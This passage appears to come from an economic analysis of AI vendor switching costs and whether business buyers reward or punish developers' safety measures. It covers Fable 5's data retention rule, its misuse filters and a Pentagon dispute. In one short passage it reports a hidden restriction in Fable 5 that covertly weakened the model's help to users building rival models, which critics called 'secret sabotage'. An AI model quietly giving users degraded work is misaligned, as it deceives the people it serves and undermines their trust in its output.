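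- One startup got a chat group with OpenAI's engineers, who helped it with Codex. Its chat group with Anthropic had only salespeople.

The credits and the engineers reduce the customer's migration costs, as in the second row of the payback table. DataCamp's offer would instead replace one vendor's switching costs with another's, because once the company's programmers had given up the other tools, going back would mean retraining them and losing the discount. DataCamp's chief executive said the total saving could reach 80 to 90 per cent, but he was still negotiating with OpenAI at the time, and publicity might have helped him get better terms.

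CodeRabbit, a code-review service that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, also changed its main supplier from Anthropic to OpenAI within six months, according to Parekh. These companies were mostly technology companies whose own engineers could make the change. A manufacturer that relied on consultants to connect its first model would probably find the same offer less attractive.

Customers without such contracts can switch back just as quickly. OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic in customer spending on OpenRouter, but Anthropic regained first place after Opus 5.5 came out. For about a week in October, customers there spent twice as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's. Replit has signed a large contract with OpenAI and may not be able to switch back as easily.

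In all these accounts, the customers bargained over price, volume and support. None is on record as asking for an outside safety audit or stronger protection against misuse. Journalists might have left such requests out, and some customers may have made them privately. But Replit had very strong bargaining power, and the reports suggest it used that power to get a lower price.

### What a retention rate of 900 per cent means

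Investors often measure customer loyalty by net revenue retention. To calculate it, they take the customers a vendor had a year ago and compare what those customers spend now with what they spent then:

*net revenue retention = spending now by last year's customers / their spending last year*

Anthropic's existing customers, taken together, now spend about $900 for every $100 they spent a year earlier, a rate of roughly 900 per cent. That is far above the minimum of 140 per cent that PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes estimated in June, and it shows that these customers want much more of what Anthropic sells.

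A vendor can have high revenue retention even after losing many of its customers, so the figure doesn't show that customers are locked in. For example, a vendor might have ten customers that each spent $100,000 last year, $1 million in all. If all ten stay and each spends $900,000 this year, retention is 900 per cent. It is also 900 per cent if five leave and the other five each spend $1.8 million.

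A customer can also pay a vendor more while giving it a smaller share of the work. Suppose a company's AI budget grows from $100,000, all spent on Claude, to $2 million, with 45 per cent going to Claude. Anthropic's revenue from the company rises ninefold, but the company now does most of its work with rivals and could easily move the rest. Something like this may have happened at Rippling, although its total spending is not public.

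Gross revenue retention would be more useful, because it counts the revenue lost from customers who leave or cut back and ignores growth from the others. In the example where half the customers leave, it would be 50 per cent. But a high figure could mean either that customers like the product or that they can't leave. The best evidence would be how many customers stay after the vendor raises its price or the product gets worse.

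### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 looks like a natural test of forced switching. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic cut off all customers from both models, so they had to find another model whatever their contracts said.

The shutdown was a weak test of switching costs because it came only three days after the launch (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Few companies could have rebuilt a major product around Fable in that time, and most of those trying it could go back to what they had used the week before, often an older Claude model. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many moved to another developer, how long they took or how many came back.

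The limited evidence suggests that Anthropic kept most of its business. It was slightly ahead of OpenAI in Ramp's June data, and its revenue kept growing in the third quarter. Some companies started offering or using Fable once it was available again. Harvey, the legal AI company, used it for its hardest tasks that summer, and Replit's guide to its model selector lists Fable 5 as an option. Replit later moved most of its spending to OpenAI, reportedly because of the discount rather than the shutdown.

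A sudden shutdown of a model that companies had used for a year would be a much harder test. Tursio now needs a couple of weeks to migrate. If each day without a working product cost it $30,000, two weeks would cost $420,000. Spending $100,000 a year to keep a second vendor connected and tested would then be worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a shutdown was above about 24 per cent. That threshold would be lower if the company also used the second vendor to bargain over prices.

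Having a second vendor ready would also remove most of the $400,000 migration cost in the payback example. The company could then respond to a small price difference or a bad safety report that it would otherwise have had to ignore.

### Rules to make switching cheaper

The European Union and the United Kingdom have tried to make it easier to leave a cloud provider. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar services a right to switch. As adopted in 2023, the Act lets providers require no more than two months' notice and normally requires them to complete the transfer within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, it also bans switching charges, including fees for moving data out.

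That ban would make little difference to the company in the payback example. Its prompts and documents are small files that are already cheap to move. The Act doesn't remove the work of adapting old prompts to a new model, and a discount that the customer loses by leaving early may not count as a switching charge. The law should help more when a company moves between clouds, particularly if its agents need to search large stores of data.

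The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market and concluded that competition was "not working well" (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). It recommended looking further at Amazon and Microsoft. By October 2026 both companies had reduced their switching fees, but the CMA said they must do more (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). The remaining barriers also affect customers who want to use several clouds at once (Reuters, 2026, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*).

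The CMA has focused on Microsoft's business software. In October it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in that area, which would let the CMA set rules for how Microsoft treats customers and rivals. The consultation described in the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) has closed. Such rules could matter for AI if Microsoft's terms make it expensive to run its software on another company's cloud, because a customer might then choose AI models from Microsoft's catalogue for reasons unrelated to the models.

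EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) describes a questionnaire, due back on 3 December, that the CMA was using to collect evidence on two technical obstacles to switching clouds. IAM (identity and access management) controls which people and programs may use which data, and Kubernetes is software for running applications across many machines. An agent that reads a bank's customer records relies on IAM permissions, so common standards for them could make it cheaper to move agents between clouds.

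Neither set of rules covers how quickly developers retire models. Longer notice of retirements would probably help a company like Tursio more than free data transfers. Its first migration took about two months, so three months' notice left it little time to compare vendors on anything except whether their models worked.

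## Whether buyers reward or punish safety measures

Being able to switch vendors cheaply doesn't mean a company cares enough about safety to leave a careless developer or pay more for a careful one. Researchers have asked the public what they would pay for some kinds of protection, but nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with purchasing managers. The best evidence about businesses is therefore how they reacted when a developer's safety measures interfered with their work.

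### What people say they would pay

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each person chose six times between two imaginary subscriptions, or could take neither. The subscriptions varied at random in monthly price and in three other ways: whether people reviewed users' conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained advertising. Because the features varied at random, Zou could convert each one into dollars:

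*value of a feature = effect of the feature on choices / effect of one dollar on choices*

Keeping human reviewers out raised the chance that someone chose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, while each extra dollar lowered it by about one point. Based on the unrounded figures, avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month, compared with $6.46 for avoiding advertising and $2.97 for keeping conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

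These sums look too high. OpenAI's Business plan costs $30 per user a month, and it's hard to believe that ordinary users would pay more than a third extra to keep reviewers out. Zou, who works for the company Profound, describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices. The calculation also excludes every choice in which someone took neither plan.

Other people care less. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025) ran a choice experiment with 957 women in China for *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*. Whether a chatbot collected background information about the women had no significant effect on their choices, though practical information had a strong effect.

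A reputation for trustworthiness may bring in customers without letting a developer charge them more. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), each additional unit of trust in AI multiplied by 1.52 the odds that a person would pay something each month for its help, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 60 per cent. Among those who would pay, trust had no significant effect on the amount.

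Trust doesn't guarantee market share either. In Zou's survey, 59 per cent of the people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT trusted Claude more. Yet only 7 per cent of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58 per cent for ChatGPT. About a third of each assistant's users had a paid plan. Claude's reputation may not have spread far, since most people who knew of it but hadn't used it left it out of their three most trusted assistants.

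Surveys of businesses tend to ask what matters to them without naming a price. The research firm Futurum found that 51 per cent of organisations counted data handling and privacy among their main criteria for choosing an AI vendor, while 45 per cent counted price. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, Wang and colleagues found that over a third of large companies preferred closed models, partly for data security. A manager could give either answer and still refuse to pay 5 per cent more. Both results also concern safety for the buyer, so they don't show what companies would pay to protect anyone else.

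### Why stated amounts run high

More than 80 per cent of Zou's respondents were concerned about how AI companies use their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. One reason is that survey respondents don't have to spend real money. Another is that a survey shows privacy terms to people who would otherwise never read them. About 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and people who did know took more steps to protect themselves. Users can also delete their history or open a temporary chat for free, which helps explain the gap.

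People can choose differently when real money is at stake. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) paid 610 people to take part in a simulated shopping task. A personalised AI assistant earned them more at first, but it needed their data, which might leak to a pricing algorithm that would then offer them a worse deal. A control group faced a random surcharge of the same amount, with no data leak.

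When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, about half used the personalised assistant, the same as in the control group. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 per cent, the risk put many of them off. A developer might therefore win cautious customers by publishing a precise failure rate, even one that isn't especially low.

The participants could then bid for a privacy label that would protect them from a leak in a second round. On average they bid at least as much as the label was worth to them in cash. That is better evidence than Zou's because the bids were binding. But only $2 was at stake in the bargaining, and the label came with a guarantee of accuracy that no real AI vendor can give.

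Erlei and colleagues contrast this with earlier field experiments, in which many shoppers wouldn't pay even a modest premium for privacy. They also cite research showing that people often demand a lot of money to give up private information but will pay very little to protect it. If businesses behave similarly, a developer will face strong resistance if it removes a protection customers already have, but will earn little by selling them a new one.

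### What Fair Trade coffee can show

Researchers on ethical shopping have found the same gap between answers and purchases. Most consumers say in surveys that they would pay more for products like Fair Trade coffee, but Hiscox, Broukhim and Litwin point out in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, a study of eBay auctions, that there was no clear evidence of this in actual purchases. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) make much the same point about clothes made under fair labour standards in *The Socially Conscious Consumer*, which reports a test in 111 Banana Republic factory stores.

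The clearest results come from an American grocery chain, where the two most popular coffees carried either a Fair Trade label or a generic one. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports that the Fair Trade label raised sales by almost 10 per cent. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose by 8 per cent, but when the price of the cheaper one rose by 9 per cent, its sales fell by 30 per cent and its revenue by about 24 per cent.

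The drop in sales of the cheaper coffee implies a price elasticity of about −4, a much stronger response than economists have measured on OpenRouter. Many of the coffee's buyers presumably liked the idea of helping farmers but switched to another coffee when helping cost more. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for certifying AI developers, says that certification works only if the customers who care have enough buying power to cover its cost. Of the two coffees, only the expensive one could have met that condition.

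Fair Trade is a useful comparison because the extra money helps strangers, as safety for others does. But several things make it easier to sell ethical coffee than ethical software:

- A shopper who pays 8 per cent more for a $12 bag of coffee spends about a dollar of their own money. A manager who pays 8 per cent more on a $2 million AI bill spends $160,000 of somebody else's and has to justify it.
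- Each extra bag sold sends a little more money to farmers. A single company's payment makes almost no difference to whether a developer keeps a safeguard against biological weapons.
- Coffee shoppers see a familiar label on the shelf. AI models have no equivalent, and a label alone may not persuade anyone. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), calling a car's AI "trustworthy" had no significant effect on whether people felt positive about it or believed that it served their interests.

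Unlike most shoppers, a business has a motive to choose a safer model because it can advertise that choice to its own customers. A travel agency might pay more for a safer model if it came with a badge for the agency's website. The agency would be paying partly for marketing, but the developer could still spend the money on safety.

### How customers responded to Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 is a better guide to how businesses behave, because the model came with several safety measures that affected paying customers. A requirement to retain data for 30 days, meant for catching misuse, caused the most trouble. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, consumer accounts were unaffected because the company already kept their data. The change affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, and who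 therefore lost an existing protection.

Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 in their internal version of GitHub Copilot. Kanchwala (2026), in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic could keep flagged prompts for up to two years. But Microsoft's staff could still use other Claude models that stored no data, so Microsoft rejected one product without leaving Anthropic.

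According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, health-care providers and law firms couldn't adopt the new models because storing their data would have broken privacy rules. A discount wouldn't have helped them, though it might have swayed customers who only disliked the retention requirement.

OpenAI saw an opportunity and in August previewed a system that would look for misuse without needing access to sensitive customer data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, said a developer needs to look at more than one conversation because somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one chat, then ask about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic still maintained that it had to retain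 data to catch such people.

Anthropic gave way to customers with Fable 5.1. CX Today quotes the company as responding to their feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards". On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep the data themselves. Two days later, Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the new monitoring system was in public beta.

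Customer pressure therefore changed this safeguard without removing it. Anthropic can still look for misuse, and it says the new system is as good as any at preventing it. The banks got their privacy back, perhaps at no loss to outsiders. OpenAI's alternative probably strengthened the complaints, since customers who cared about privacy could now threaten to switch.

It's much less clear how many customers left. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so there was no mass departure, though the retention rule is one of several reasons he gives for slowing growth. Price is another plausible reason. In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that customers were choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. The June suspension of Fable 5 makes the early figures even harder to interpret.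 The public evidence shows that customers complained and some avoided the model, but it doesn't show that many left Anthropic because of the rule.

Anthropic could use its own records to estimate the retention rule's effect on Fable's sales. The rule changed nothing for companies that had always let Anthropic keep their data, so they can serve as a comparison group. Suppose that after the rule ended, Fable's share of spending rose by 8 percentage points among companies that had insisted on zero retention and by 3 points among the others. The 5-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much business Fable had lost because of the rule, provided that nothing else had affected the two groups differently.

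### Weaker answers and a hidden restriction

Fable 5 also had filters for dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay published that June, Anthropic passed requests that triggered a filter to an older, weaker model and told the user. The customers' feedback on safeguards may have included complaints about this, but there are no public figures on how often it happened or whether anyone left because of it.

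A filter like this can cost a customer far more than it costs to run. Suppose a drug company sends Fable 100,000 harmless requests a month at $1 each, and the filter wrongly diverts 2 per cent of them. If an employee earning $60 an hour has to spend 15 minutes fixing each weak answer, the false alarms cost $30,000 a month, as much as a 30 per cent price rise. A developer that halved its false alarms would save this customer $15,000 a month, so customers give it a strong commercial reason to make its filters more precise, but also to make them less strict.

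The third measure was the hidden restriction on helping users develop rival frontier models. According to the essay, researchers found it within hours in Fable's 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the restriction "secret sabotage". About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made it visible to users.

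Anthropic responded to this complaint faster than to any of the others, and few customers, if any, had to leave first. The fix was also easy, because Anthropic kept the restriction and only had to add a notice. The known critics were researchers and a policy expert, not large customers threatening to cancel contracts. But any business has reason to object to a model that might secretly give it bad work, and Anthropic may have acted before its customers had time to object.

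Some safety measures are meant to drive customers away. In its share prospectus, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). At the third quarter's level of revenue, that would be between $840 million and $1.2 billion a quarter. Not every violation is dangerous, and a customer may have broken a rule in only a small part of its use. Still, enforcing rules can cost a developer substantial revenue even if customers who follow them don't mind.

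### The refusal of unrestricted military use

The US government punished Anthropic much more openly than any company did. After Anthropic refused in February 2026 to lift its limits on military use, the defence secretary declared it a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract and told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars in revenue at risk. In March a judge blocked the orders as likely retaliation, but a second designation was still in force in June.

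The contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in late May, which the essay treats as a sign that the market had noticed its refusal and approved.

That inference is weak. Investors set the valuation, and they may have cared only about Anthropic's sales, which were already rising fast. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) gives revenue of $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, and an annual rate of about $10 billion by late 2025. The Andreessen Horowitz survey, published on 30 January before the dispute became public, found that Anthropic had gained more ground among large companies since May 2025 than any other leading developer. Technology chiefs credited its models' growing abilities, especially in coding. These figures can't show whether Anthropic would have grown faster or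 slower without the refusal.

Dubach thinks safety is more likely to hold Anthropic back than to give it a lasting advantage, because it brings legal trouble, delays some products and reduces the number of customers the company can serve. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports the points about legal trouble and fewer customers. But the Pentagon was an unusual customer, because it could try to stop others from buying too.

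### Safety that buyers can and cannot see

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* uses the military dispute to argue that markets reward only the safety measures customers can see. Customers can read about a developer that defies the Pentagon and see a notice when a filter diverts their request, but they can't easily tell whether the same developer delayed training a dangerous model. Visible caution can therefore build a brand and win contracts, while caution in training costs money and earns nothing. If the paper is right, competition will encourage developers to adopt the safety measures that look best to customers.

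The essay's main evidence is a series of ratings by SaferAI, an independent organisation that grades how well AI developers manage risk. In October 2024 SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 because the company had replaced measurable safety limits with vaguer ones. A year later it cut the score to 1.7. Neither cut seems to have hurt Anthropic, whose value rose by more than $900 billion while the lower ratings were public.

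Wang and colleagues' survey shows the same pattern among customers as among investors. About 80 per cent of large companies were comfortable buying directly from model developers in January 2026, up from about 40 per cent in March 2024. SaferAI made both cuts between those dates, so trust in the leading developers was growing while an outside expert's opinion of one of them was getting worse.

But SaferAI's ratings were public, so this safety wasn't really invisible. A bank's purchasing team could have looked up the score in a few minutes. Perhaps the team had never heard of SaferAI, or perhaps it knew the score and didn't care, since a promise to pause training mostly protects people outside the bank. It might also have cared but stayed because the other developers' scores were no better. The essay's explanation fits only the first possibility, and each would need a different remedy. For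 example, publicity would help if buyers were unaware but not if they were indifferent.

The retention rule is also a problem for the argument, because customers hated it even though it was about as visible as a safety measure can be. The table sorts the evidence by whom each measure protects and whether buyers could see it.

| Measure | Whom it mainly protects | Could buyers see it? | What buyers did |
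|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy label in Erlei and colleagues' experiment | The buyer | Yes | Bid at least its cash value, on average |
| Fair Trade label on coffee | Outsiders | Yes | Bought more, but many refused to pay more for the cheaper coffee |
| Fable 5's data retention | Outsiders, at the buyer's expense | Yes | Complained, and some avoided the model |
| Refusal of unrestricted military use | Outsiders | Yes | The Pentagon left; the effect on others is unknown |
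| Promise to pause dangerous training | Outsiders | Only by following policies or ratings | No known reaction |

Buyers are clearly more willing to pay for their own safety when they can see it. Data security is normally hidden, and people paid for it once a reliable label revealed it. When a measure protects others, visibility seems to matter less than whether the measure inconveniences the buyer. Businesses tolerated the protections that inconvenienced them little and fought the one that threatened their privacy. Nothing in the table shows a business paying extra for a measure that protected only other people, though nobody has looked for this very carefully.

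### An experiment with real contracts

Researchers could measure a safety premium by varying prices in a cloud marketplace or by having companies bid real money for a safeguard. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a bidding method that could be adapted for this. Participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models, and the researchers picked one model at random. Anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing that model could buy access at that cost, and everyone else got nothing.

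Under this method, a company gains nothing by bidding more or less than a safeguard is worth to it, and may lose by doing so. Suppose a company values an extra safeguard at 4 per cent of its AI bill. After it bids, the researchers draw a price at random, and the company buys at that price if its bid is high enough. If the price is 3 per cent, a company that bid 4 pays less than the safeguard is worth to it, but one that bid 2 misses a good deal. If the price is 5 per cent, a company that bid 6 overpays.

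The researchers could recruit companies about to renew their contracts and divide them at random into three groups. Each company would bid for an improved version of the model it already used, so nobody would have to sell a model with weaker protection than the current one.

- **Protection for the buyer.** The improved version leaks confidential data less often.
- **Protection for others, in private.** The improved version is better at refusing the company's own users when they ask for help with biological weapons. The company agrees not to advertise this.
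- **Protection for others, in public.** The safeguard is the same as in the second group, but the company may tell its customers about it.

The second group's bids would come closest to measuring what companies will pay to protect strangers, although some might bid because they feared a lawsuit. The difference between the second and third groups' bids would show how much of the premium was for publicity.

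The number of companies needed depends on how much their bids vary. For the usual standards of statistical reliability, a rough rule is

*companies per group = 16 × (standard deviation of bids / difference to detect)²*

If bids had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the researchers would need 64 companies in each group to detect a difference of 5 points, and 400 to detect a difference of 2. The smaller study seems feasible for a large cloud marketplace. The larger one would be expensive, but even a 2 per cent premium could decide whether a developer can afford a safeguard.

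The companies should also have to renew at the same price a year later, because some managers will pay for a safeguard while researchers are watching and then drop it from the next budget.

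## How many customers must leave before a developer changes course

A developer that cares only about profit will adopt a safety measure once refusing it costs more than providing it. When customers leave over the refusal, the developer loses the profit it made on them but saves the cost of the measure. The two are equal when the share of revenue lost is

*break-even share = yearly cost of the measure / (yearly revenue × margin)*

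The margin is the part of each dollar of revenue that remains after the cost of running the models.

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue and a 50 per cent margin, so it makes $5 billion a year before research and other overheads. A safety measure would cost $200 million a year, or 4 per cent of that $5 billion. If customers who provide more than 4 per cent of its revenue, or $400 million, would leave without the measure, the developer should adopt it.

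At a profit margin of 80 per cent the threshold falls to 2.5 per cent, and at 10 per cent it rises to 20 per cent. A price war lowers margins, so it weakens customers' threats to leave, because the developer loses less profit when each customer goes.

### Sales lost because of the measure

The developer could try to recover the $200 million by raising all its prices by 2 per cent. If customers who provide 1 per cent of revenue left because of the increase, it would lose $50 million in profit and collect $198 million from the rest. The measure would then cost a net $52 million, and the break-even share would fall to about 1 per cent. But if 5 per cent left, the measure would cost $260 million and the break-even share would rise to 5.2 per cent. In that case, the developer would do better to leave its prices unchanged and pay for the measure itself.

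Delaying a release can cost a developer more than the measure that causes the delay. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models released within the previous six months. If the same were true of the $10 billion developer, its recent models would bring in about $670 million a month. If the measure delayed the next release by a month, and customers kept using the old model but spent 10 per cent less, the developer would lose about $33 million in profit, which would add 0.7 percentage points to the threshold. If a rival had just released a better model and half of that spending disappeared for the month, the developer would lose $167 million in profit, which would add 3.3 points.

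The smaller loss is probably more typical. Customers often move to a new model because it has replaced the one they were using, so if the new one had been late, they would have spent much of that 80 per cent on an older model. A developer with several recent models could also keep selling the others if one was delayed.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the model's parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. However, a stolen model would hurt Anthropic as well as the public, so it had a selfish reason to wait even if no customers asked it to.

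### Scarce computing power

In the calculation so far, the developer stops paying for the computing power that departing customers used. If other customers are waiting for that capacity, the developer can sell it to them. If it resells half of the freed capacity at the same price, it loses half as much profit, and the break-even share doubles to 8 per cent.

| What happens to the freed capacity | Break-even share |
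|---|---|
| The developer stops paying for it | 4% |
| Other customers buy half of it | 8% |
| Other customers buy 90 per cent of it | 40% |
| It stands idle, but the developer must still pay for it | 2% |

Anthropic seems to have had customers waiting in 2026. Patience reports a November survey by Futurum in which 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 per cent for ChatGPT. Some of these limits come from the customer's own plan, so the survey doesn't prove that Anthropic had run out of chips. But *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company also bought $5 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter. It buys this capacity when demand exceeds what its long-term contracts supply.

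Short-term capacity is expensive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic blamed it for most of a $567 million operating loss. If the last customers a developer serves need capacity that costs 80 cents for every dollar they pay, losing them reduces the developer's profit by only 20 cents per dollar of lost revenue. The break-even share in the example is then 10 per cent.

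Customers could gain influence once Anthropic's long-term capacity arrives. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic lost $42bn in 2025 as revenue grew 12-fold, Reuters reports* (2026), Anthropic had agreed by September to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, with about 80 per cent of that either impossible to cancel or owed however much capacity it uses. If demand then fell short, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips each departing customer left idle, as in the last row of the table.

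The developer could, however, give the chips that served those customers to its researchers. Kahn puts Anthropic's spending on computing for research at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. A boycott might therefore speed up the next model, the opposite of what customers wanted if they left because they thought the developer was moving too fast.

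### Where the departing customers go

The break-even share predicts what the developer will do, but not whether the public ends up safer. When a careful developer adds a safeguard, some customers may move to a vendor with weaker ones. If *h* is the expected harm from a given amount of work, the safeguard reduces total harm only if the share of work that moves is below

*(h before − h after) / (h at the other vendor − h after)*

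Suppose a safeguard cuts the harm from a developer's model from 10 units to 6. If another vendor's model causes 30 units for the same work, the safeguard increases total harm once more than a sixth of the work has moved there. If that model causes only 12 units, the threshold rises to two thirds.

The formula treats all customers alike, so it probably overstates the danger. A law firm that moves its contract reviews to a less careful vendor will not use the new model to build a weapon. Moving a public chatbot creates more risk because strangers can use it. Customers who switch also give the less careful vendor more money to spend on its next model.

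Customers can also stay with a careful developer while avoiding the safeguard. Kanchwala reported that the Microsoft employees who couldn't use Fable 5 could still use other Claude models.

Customers who leave a careless developer can help even if they are too few to change its policy, because their own work moves to a safer developer. But if computing power is scarce, other customers take their place and the careless developer's model does almost as much work as before.

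### Who is large enough

In 2025 two customers each provided 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to McEachran. Total revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion, so each customer paid about $550 million. Either customer could have passed the 4 per cent or the 8 per cent threshold by leaving alone.

Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one buyer. Its five largest customers provided about 25 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10 per cent. They averaged about 5 per cent each, so the loss of one average customer among them would pass the 4 per cent threshold but not the 8 per cent one. The change had begun by 2025, when VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* cited a source close to the company who said that the rest of its business had grown more than elevenfold in a year.

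The thresholds are lower with Anthropic's own figures. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and it told a business partner that its gross margin was around 75 per cent, according to Parekh. A $200 million measure would break even at about $267 million in lost revenue, or 0.4 per cent of the annual total. The table shows how many customers of different sizes would have to leave to cause that loss.

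| Yearly spending per customer | Customers needed |
|---|---|
| $2.2 billion, about the average for the five largest | 1 |
| $10 million | 27 |
| $100,000 | 2,667 |

Sacra, which researches technology companies, counts more than 11,900 Anthropic customers worth at least $100,000 each. The smallest of them would have to organise thousands of companies to reach the threshold without help from larger customers.

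A safeguard that runs on every request becomes more expensive as a developer grows. One that cost 2 per cent of revenue would cost Anthropic about $1.4 billion a year, and would break even if it kept customers worth 2.7 per cent of revenue from leaving. Losing one average top-five customer could still exceed that threshold. These figures use the average margin and assume that nobody else wants the capacity departing customers would free up. If Anthropic could resell 90 per cent of that capacity, the threshold would rise to 27 per cent, and even losing all five of its largest customers would fall just short.

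Contracts would not stop most of these customers from leaving. Kahn reports that customers had promised Anthropic about $10.8 billion in future payments as of June 2026, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic is trying to move businesses onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments that they can't cancel.

### Why the biggest customers may not ask

The customers with the most influence may have little interest in using it to push for safety. Anthropic hasn't named its two largest customers of 2025, but some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to 凤凰网. Both are coding tools that offer Claude alongside rival models. Parekh lists Cursor and Meta among Anthropic's biggest customers in 2026.

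A safety charge hurts a company that resells a model inside its own product more than it hurts an ordinary business. If a company sells a coding tool for $20 a month and spends $12 of that on models, a 5 per cent safety charge on the models would cost it 60 cents per subscriber, or 7.5 per cent of the remaining $8. If it raised its price, programmers could switch to another tool. It would also get the complaints when a safeguard refused a harmless request. Such a company may demand protection for its subscribers' code, but it would probably resist paying for much else.

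Large customers may also be competitors. Meta develops its own models, Cursor has trained one, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft. A competitor might welcome a safeguard that slowed Anthropic down or annoyed its users. But if that competitor campaigned for a common standard, it would have to meet the standard too.

Amazon and Google have more influence over Anthropic than any ordinary customer. They sell Claude to their cloud customers, supply much of Anthropic's computing power and own shares in the company. Either could insist on a safeguard, but each would lose sales and damage its own investment if it stopped selling Claude. Google also sells a competing model, Gemini.

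### Buying together

Smaller companies could reach the threshold by agreeing on a minimum safety standard and buying only from vendors that meet it. In the $10 billion example, 40 companies that each spend $10 million a year would be enough. Few would want to go first, though, for fear that the others would free-ride.

A conditional pledge would deal with that fear. Each company would promise to apply the standard only after others with enough combined spending had signed, so nobody would pay anything until the group was large enough to influence the developer. If the developer then raised all its prices by 2 per cent, each signatory would pay $200,000 more a year, as would customers of the same size that hadn't signed. Companies could still refuse to sign and hope that others would, or leave for a cheaper vendor. The pledge would work best in an industry where most competitors signed.

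Competition law limits what companies may agree on as buyers. A published safety standard that any vendor could meet would be easier to defend than an agreement to boycott one developer or hold down its prices.

The standard would then have to go into contracts. Useful clauses might require the developer to:

- publish the results of misuse tests before it releases a model;
- report serious safety incidents to customers within a few days;
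- let customers leave without losing their discounts if it weakens a named safeguard.

The last clause makes the threat to leave more credible by cutting the cost of leaving over a broken safety promise. For the company in the earlier payback example, that cost would fall from $650,000 to $400,000.

A contract clause that covers only one customer's service does almost nothing to protect other people. If a bank's contract gives it a version of the model that refuses to help with cyberattacks, attackers will use the ordinary version. To protect others, the clause has to cover the model the developer sells to everyone. A single customer that provides a small share of the developer's revenue is unlikely to win such a large concession.

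Few companies have the experts to use a right to audit a leading model on their own. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, 40 companies could share one for $50,000 each. The auditor could also issue a certificate that other buyers could rely on, and that model routers could use in their approved lists, without another audit. But the developer shouldn't choose the auditor, because an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

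Insurers could make these standards a condition of cover. A company that wanted insurance against AI accidents might have to use certified models, just as a warehouse might have to install sprinklers. This should work for leaks and ordinary cyberattacks, but much less well for the catastrophes that Nolan reported insurers may be unable to cover.

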